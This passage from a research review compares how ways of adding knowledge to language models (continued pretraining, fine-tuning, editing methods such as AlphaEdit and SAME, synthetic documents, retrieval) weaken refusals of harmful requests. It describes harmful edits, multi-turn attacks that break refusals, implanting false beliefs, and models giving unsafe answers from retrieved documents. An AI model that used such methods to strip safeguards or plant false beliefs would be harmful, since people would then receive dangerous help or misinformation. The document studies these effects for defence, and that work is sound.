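| 20% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 31.7% | 21.6% | 53.6% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 55.4% | 61.1% | 43.7% | 25.0% | 31.0% | 16.7% |

Under SAME, Llama's rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1% when 50 of 1,000 edits were harmful. In a separate run of 100 edits, all harmful, it reached 25.7%, about twice the unedited model's rate. Wang and colleagues describe that run's results as very close to the unedited models', but this is true only of Qwen (10.6% against 9.7%). They acknowledge that SAME also doesn't protect against false facts in polite language, such as wrong medical advice.

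SAME and its tests both draw on BeaverTails, which could make its results look better than they should. In a test with a different kind of prompt, another language model tried for up to ten turns to overcome the edited model's refusals. When 20% of the edits in training were harmful, it succeeded in 2 of 82 conversations with SAME and 51 of 82 with AlphaEdit, so the protection isn't limited to familiar questions.

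#### Which part of SAME does the work?

Wang and colleagues removed the safety direction from one or both steps while keeping the new projector. Harmful edits made up 20% of the mixture. The AlphaEdit row comes from their main experiment, which used the same mixture.

| Version | Compliance, Llama | Generalisation, Llama | Specificity, Llama | Compliance, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 54.1% | 93.6% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
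| New projector only | 42.0% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 13.3% |
| Direction in the weight change only | 39.4% | 93.6% | 73.1% | 12.7% |
| Direction in the target only | 43.7% | 93.4% | 73.3% | 12.0% |
| Full SAME | 31.7% | 89.8% | 77.7% | 10.6% |

On Qwen, the projector seems to account for nearly all of the reduction in compliance. Compliance was already 40 points lower under SAME without a safety direction than under AlphaEdit, and adding the direction made a difference that could be noise. On Llama, the projector accounts for about 12 points of the reduction and the direction for another 10, but the direction clearly helped only when SAME used it in both steps. It also reduced generalisation by about four points.

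These results support the idea that AlphaEdit pushes edits into directions that harmful requests use. They aren't conclusive, because the two projectors also differ in their Wikipedia samples and the ablation included no purely harmless edits.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Djuhera and colleagues tested three repairs on the telecom models and on chat models fine-tuned with telecom questions. One of them, SafeInstruct, adds refusal data to training. They gave the published telecom models another round of instruction tuning with 2,500 refusals mixed in.

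SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE look for layers where the telecom update conflicts with safety training. For each layer they take the difference between the chat and base weights, $V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$, and compute

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W,\, C\,\Delta W)$$

where $\Delta W$ is the telecom update and $\|V\|_F$ is the overall size of $V$. A low $\rho$ means that the update points away from the changes made by chat and safety training. If $\rho$ is below a threshold, SafeLoRA replaces the update with $C\,\Delta W$. SafeMERGE instead blends it with the update from a model fine-tuned on 1,000 safety examples, keeping 70% to 90% of the telecom update.

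| | Telecom Llama: DirectHarm4 | Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat: DirectHarm4 | Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat: telecom accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 78.2% | 36.7% | 38.7% |
| SafeInstruct | 15.5% | 8.5% | 38.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 22.8% | 10.2% | 37.3% |
| SafeMERGE | 14.3% | 6.9% | 38.5% |

Only the first column involves continued pretraining. SafeMERGE brought the telecom Llama close to the ordinary chat model's 12.2%. These scores may make SafeMERGE look slightly better than it is, because Djuhera and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the best balance of safety and telecom accuracy.

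"Repair" is also inaccurate for a model that nobody had taught to refuse. SafeInstruct probably taught the telecom Llama to refuse for the first time. SafeLoRA's success is harder to explain, since it adds no refusal data and only alters the telecom update. One explanation is that Djuhera and colleagues applied the altered update to Meta's chat model, which already refuses, but their description of the set-up doesn't make clear whether they did.

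A developer can also add back the difference between the chat and base weights, often called the chat vector, as *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* does to restore instruction following:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{updated base}} + (W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

This takes no further training. The difference should also include the changes from the developer's safety training, so adding it may restore refusals as well. Restoring them is more likely if training on the new text changed the base weights only slightly, because the chat vector was computed for the original weights. The *Primus* team's merge with the original Llama is a related repair, but nobody has measured its effect on refusal separately from that of the fine-tuning before it.

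## Which ways of adding knowledge disturb refusal least?

To fairly compare two ways of adding knowledge, researchers would need to start from the same chat model, add the same facts, and send both updated models the same harmful requests with the same template and judge. They would also need to measure how much each model learned, because an update can leave refusals intact simply because the model learned little from it. With Li and Lee's (IA)³ adapters, for instance, toxicity stayed low, but the model learned almost no Chinese.

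MEND, an editor that trains a small helper network to compute the weight changes, may be another case. Li and colleagues used it to write 1,000 CounterFact statements into Llama-2-7B-chat. Truthfulness barely moved (30.2% to 29.5%), and MMLU rose from 45.2% to 47.3%. But their ability and safety tables don't show how many of the 1,000 statements the model had learned, so we can't tell whether MEND added the knowledge with little disturbance or failed to add much of it.

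### Harm per point of knowledge

A simple yardstick divides the rise in harmful compliance by the gain in knowledge. If $H$ is the harmful-compliance rate and $K$ is the share of questions about the new material that the model answers correctly, then

$$c = \frac{H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}}{K_{\text{after}} - K_{\text{before}}}$$

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Harmful compliance | Knowledge score | Harm per point of knowledge |
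|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 5% | 40% | – |
| Continued pretraining | 17% | 70% | 12 / 30 = 0.4 |
| Editing | 9% | 44% | 4 / 4 = 1.0 |

Editing raised harm two and a half times as much as continued pretraining for each point of knowledge added, although its total increase was smaller (4 points, compared with 12).

This ratio is unreliable when the knowledge gain is small. On a test with 700 harmful prompts, the difference between 0.4 and 1.0 would be less than two standard errors, mostly because dividing by a gain of only 4 points magnifies the noise. The ratio is useless when the gain is close to zero, as it was on the Chinese exam in Li and Lee's experiment. It also assumes that compliance rises by the same amount with each point of knowledge, but Djuhera and colleagues saw compliance rise by 6 to 8 points after only 80 telecom examples. It would be better to stop both methods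 at the same knowledge score and compare the harm there.

We also can't compare ratios calculated from different papers. Dividing the telecom Llama's 66-point gap on HEx-PHI by its 10-point gain on telecom questions gives 6.6. Dividing AlphaEdit's 8.7-point rise after 2,000 edits by its gain in efficacy of roughly 90 points gives 0.1. Editing would then seem to disturb refusal almost 70 times less for each point gained, but the telecom questions cover a whole field, while efficacy covers only the 2,000 edited statements. Much of the telecom gap also probably comes from missing safety data.

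The studies of refusal described so far don't solve this problem, because none of them compares continued pretraining with editing.

### Synthetic documents against AlphaEdit

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) come closer to a fair design in *Believe It or Not*, although they studied belief rather than refusal. They tried to implant each of 24 false facts in one chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using three methods: a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning.

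Synthetic document fine-tuning is a small-scale form of continued pretraining. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the new fact is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model turns this description into 40,000 varied documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then revises them. The researchers train the chat model on these documents through a LoRA adapter, with the usual next-token loss for raw text. They also mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and start each synthetic document with a tag that they exclude from the loss. Without these two precautions, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

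AlphaEdit can't process a description several paragraphs long, so Slocum and colleagues split each one into single-sentence claims and edited those into the model. They then tested whether the model used the fact in other tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it as true in its hidden states.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact, but the model didn't use the fact consistently elsewhere. The models trained on synthetic documents applied the new baking temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven, and usually kept to it through four turns of argument with another model. Facts that contradict basic science, such as a different law of gravity, held up less well. Putting the fact in the system prompt worked about as well as training on the documents in ordinary tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged.

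This matters for the yardstick because a narrow test of knowledge can miss large differences in how well a model applies a fact. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one text, the model did about as well on direct questions but applied the fact much less in related tasks. Efficacy, the standard score for edits, is also a narrow test. If $K$ measures only recall, AlphaEdit may appear to have added as much knowledge as the documents did.

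None of these tests of belief uses harmful requests, so they don't directly measure whether the model still refuses them. Slocum and colleagues did find a drop in a different kind of refusal when they asked about events after the model's training data ended. The original model declined 50% of the time because the event was too recent, and after training on synthetic documents it declined 20% of the time. We'd expect this from a model that has learned about the event, and it doesn't imply that the model would help someone make a weapon.

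A refusal test would be fairly easy to add to this experiment. Slocum and colleagues trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents and found that belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. A researcher could therefore choose the number of documents that matches AlphaEdit's knowledge gain, then send the same harmful requests to the document-trained model and the AlphaEdit model. A third model trained only on the ordinary web pages would show how much of any damage came from the extra training. Synthetic conversations were as effective as documents at implanting facts when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, so the same set-up could also compare raw text with chat data.

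Without such a test, Li and Lee's adapter runs are the nearest guide, but they used 1 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the 40,000 synthetic documents contain. Training on fewer tokens might do less damage. But most of the synthetic-document runs implanted only one fact, and the documents for it cost about $80. At that rate, 1,000 facts would need 20 billion tokens and $80,000, although more plausible facts could be implanted with far fewer unique documents.

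### Editors that keep facts outside the original weights

Some editing methods store new facts outside the model's original weights. SERAC keeps a list of edits, a classifier that detects whether a question concerns one of them, and a small second model that answers if it does. The original model answers everything else. GRACE stores hidden states from one layer as keys and replaces the layer's output when a new hidden state is close enough to a key. WISE keeps an edited copy of a feed-forward matrix and sends questions about the edits through the copy instead of the original.

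This design gives refusals a kind of protection that ROME and MEMIT can't offer. Let $g(x) = 1$ if the stored edits affect the answer to a harmful request $x$, and $g(x) = 0$ if they don't. Every request with $g(x) = 0$ gets the original model's answer, so

$$H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}} \le \Pr\big(g(x) = 1\big)$$

where the probability is taken over the harmful test requests. If the edits affect 2% of them, compliance can rise by at most 2 points. The limit is less reassuring when the edits concern a sensitive subject. Edits about industrial chemicals could affect many requests about poisons, and SERAC would then pass those requests to a small model that may have had no safety training.

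The published results don't test this argument properly. Li and colleagues give no safety scores for SERAC or GRACE, and their ability scores for GRACE are surprisingly low. On the base version of Llama-2-7B, MMLU fell from 45.9% to 38.2% after 20 edits, 24.0% after 50 and zero after 100. Exam questions unrelated to the edits should hardly have triggered GRACE. The same rows also list a school-mathematics score of 88.6% after 20 edits, compared with 14.4% for the unedited model, and a score after 50 edits identical to ROME's. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, so GRACE needs retesting before anyone relies on the result.

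The extra components that store edits don't work with some standard software for running models efficiently. Li and colleagues needed 103 minutes to run MMLU on an unedited model with one such program, vLLM, and 840 minutes without it. Memory use and search time also grow with the number of edits. Storing the edits is quick, though, with SERAC taking 84 seconds for 100 edits to Llama-2-7B, compared with about 40 minutes for MEMIT.

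### Facts in the prompt

In-context editing places the new fact in the prompt, sometimes with a few example questions and answers that use it. Slocum and colleagues used a strong version of this, having Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and keeping the best one.

The weights stay the same, but the model's answers also depend on its prompt. Lyu and colleagues found that compliance in Llama 2-Chat ranged from zero to 16.25% with identical weights, depending on the prompt. A fact in a system prompt also precedes every request, including harmful ones, whereas SERAC brings in a fact only when it seems relevant. A sentence about a new head of state probably won't affect refusals, but a long prompt about explosives might. Slocum and colleagues don't measure this, so the closest evidence comes from retrieval, which also puts new text in the prompt.

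### Does retrieval leave refusals alone?

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested a common assumption about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), that a safe model with safe documents will give safe answers. They sent 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to answer using only those paragraphs. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to judge the answers.

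Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. An and colleagues had two models check the documents and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The last column below combines the two document columns in those proportions ($0.947 \times \text{safe} + 0.053 \times \text{unsafe}$).

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents | All retrieval |
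|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemma-7B-It | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

Unsafe documents were the most dangerous, but they were too rare to explain most of the increase. Removing them from the collection would have lowered Llama-3-8B's rate only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

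An and colleagues found two ways in which safe documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes the model put the information to a harmful use, such as turning a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to avoid pursuit. In other cases, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training didn't cover requests to summarise sources.

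Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers is misleading, since the model seems safe partly because it is bad at using documents. It correctly answered only 42.5% of the harmless questions whose answers were in the documents and refused 22.2% of them, so its knowledge gain would be small by the yardstick. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, had the highest accuracy on the same questions (77.8%) and still gave very few unsafe answers.

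In this comparison, though, the documents and the instructions changed together, and An and colleagues didn't repeat the safety test with irrelevant documents. We can't tell from their results whether the content of the documents mattered or whether any five paragraphs with the same instructions would have had a similar effect.

### Which documents do the damage?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) filled that gap with *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They used 346 harmful questions that Claude wrote from Wikipedia articles, and they chose the documents themselves instead of relying on a search system. Five open-weight models each received the questions alone, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. The table gives the share of harmful questions that the models answered correctly.

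| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some correct answers weren't harmful, such as descriptions of historical events, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used three safety classifiers and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The unsafe rates were lower than the rates in the table, but every model was still most harmful when the documents included the answer.

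Documents on the same topic had a less consistent effect. Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned roughly to the rates they had without documents or fell below them, and Phi's rate was slightly higher. Qwen became clearly more harmful, although its share of correct answers hardly changed. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused without documents, but when given some on the same topic, it noted that they lacked the information and then listed steps anyway.

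Random documents gave the lowest unsafe rates for all five models, so a longer prompt alone doesn't weaken refusals. But in many of these safe answers, the model refused because the documents didn't contain the requested information. A model that refuses for this reason may well help with a crime once the search finds a better page.

These results agree only partly with those of An and colleagues, who found that safe documents made Llama-3-8B much less safe. Here, documents without the answer didn't have that effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different models and judges, but the difference in their questions may matter more. Many of the earlier questions were broad requests for instructions, which a model can answer by combining a harmless page with its own knowledge. The newer questions are about details in a particular article, so a model without that article may have little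 to add.

It's also unclear whether retrieval disturbs refusals more than editing does. An and colleagues tested retrieval and Wang and colleagues tested editing, both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Retrieval raised the model's unsafe rate by about 9 points, while 1,000 MEMIT edits raised harmful compliance by 0.1 points. But the unmodified model's rate was 0.3% in one study and 12.3% in the other, so the tests are very different. The knowledge added also differed, since retrieval gave the model access to 20 million paragraphs. The retrieval result does show that refusals can change even when the weights don't. One advantage of retrieval is that its effect on refusal ends when the documents are removed from the prompt.

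### Comparing the routes

The confidence column refers to what we know about refusal, not to how well each route adds knowledge.

| Route | Knowledge it suits | Do the original weights change? | Best safety evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining of a chat model | A field or language | Yes, unless an adapter holds the update | Li and Lee: toxic answers to Chinese prompts rose from 0.22% to 5.74% | Low; no harmful requests |
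| Continued pretraining of a base model, then chat training | A field | Yes | Weerawardhena and colleagues: the finished model handled 92% of HarmBench prompts safely | Good that a safe result is possible; low on the effect of the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A task or a large set of questions | Yes, unless an adapter holds the update | Djuhera and colleagues: compliance rose by 16 to 32 points with 600,000 examples | Fairly high that refusals can weaken |
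| Synthetic document fine-tuning | A few facts that the model must use in its reasoning | No, an adapter holds the update | No refusal result from Slocum and colleagues | Very low |
| Locate-and-edit | Hundreds of separate facts, perhaps 1,000 | Yes | Wang and colleagues: no measurable rise after 1,000 harmless edits | Moderate for the tested models |
| SERAC, GRACE and WISE | Separate facts | No | Only the argument from their design | Low |
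| In-context editing | A few facts | No | Indirect evidence from retrieval | Low |
| Retrieval | Large or changing collections | No | An and colleagues: large increases in most of 11 models | Fairly high that refusals can weaken; low on the size |

Only a few pairs of methods can be ranked. MEMIT disturbed refusals less than AlphaEdit after 2,000 harmless edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but that ranking may not hold for other models. In all five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, retrieving random harmless documents led to fewer unsafe answers than retrieving documents that contained the harmful answer. Most of the models in An and colleagues' study were safer without retrieval, but a developer who needs the documents can't leave them out.

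The evidence doesn't support ranking continued pretraining against editing, either of them against retrieval, or adapters against full training. Adding refusal data may matter more than any of these choices. It sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests when Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on telecom questions.
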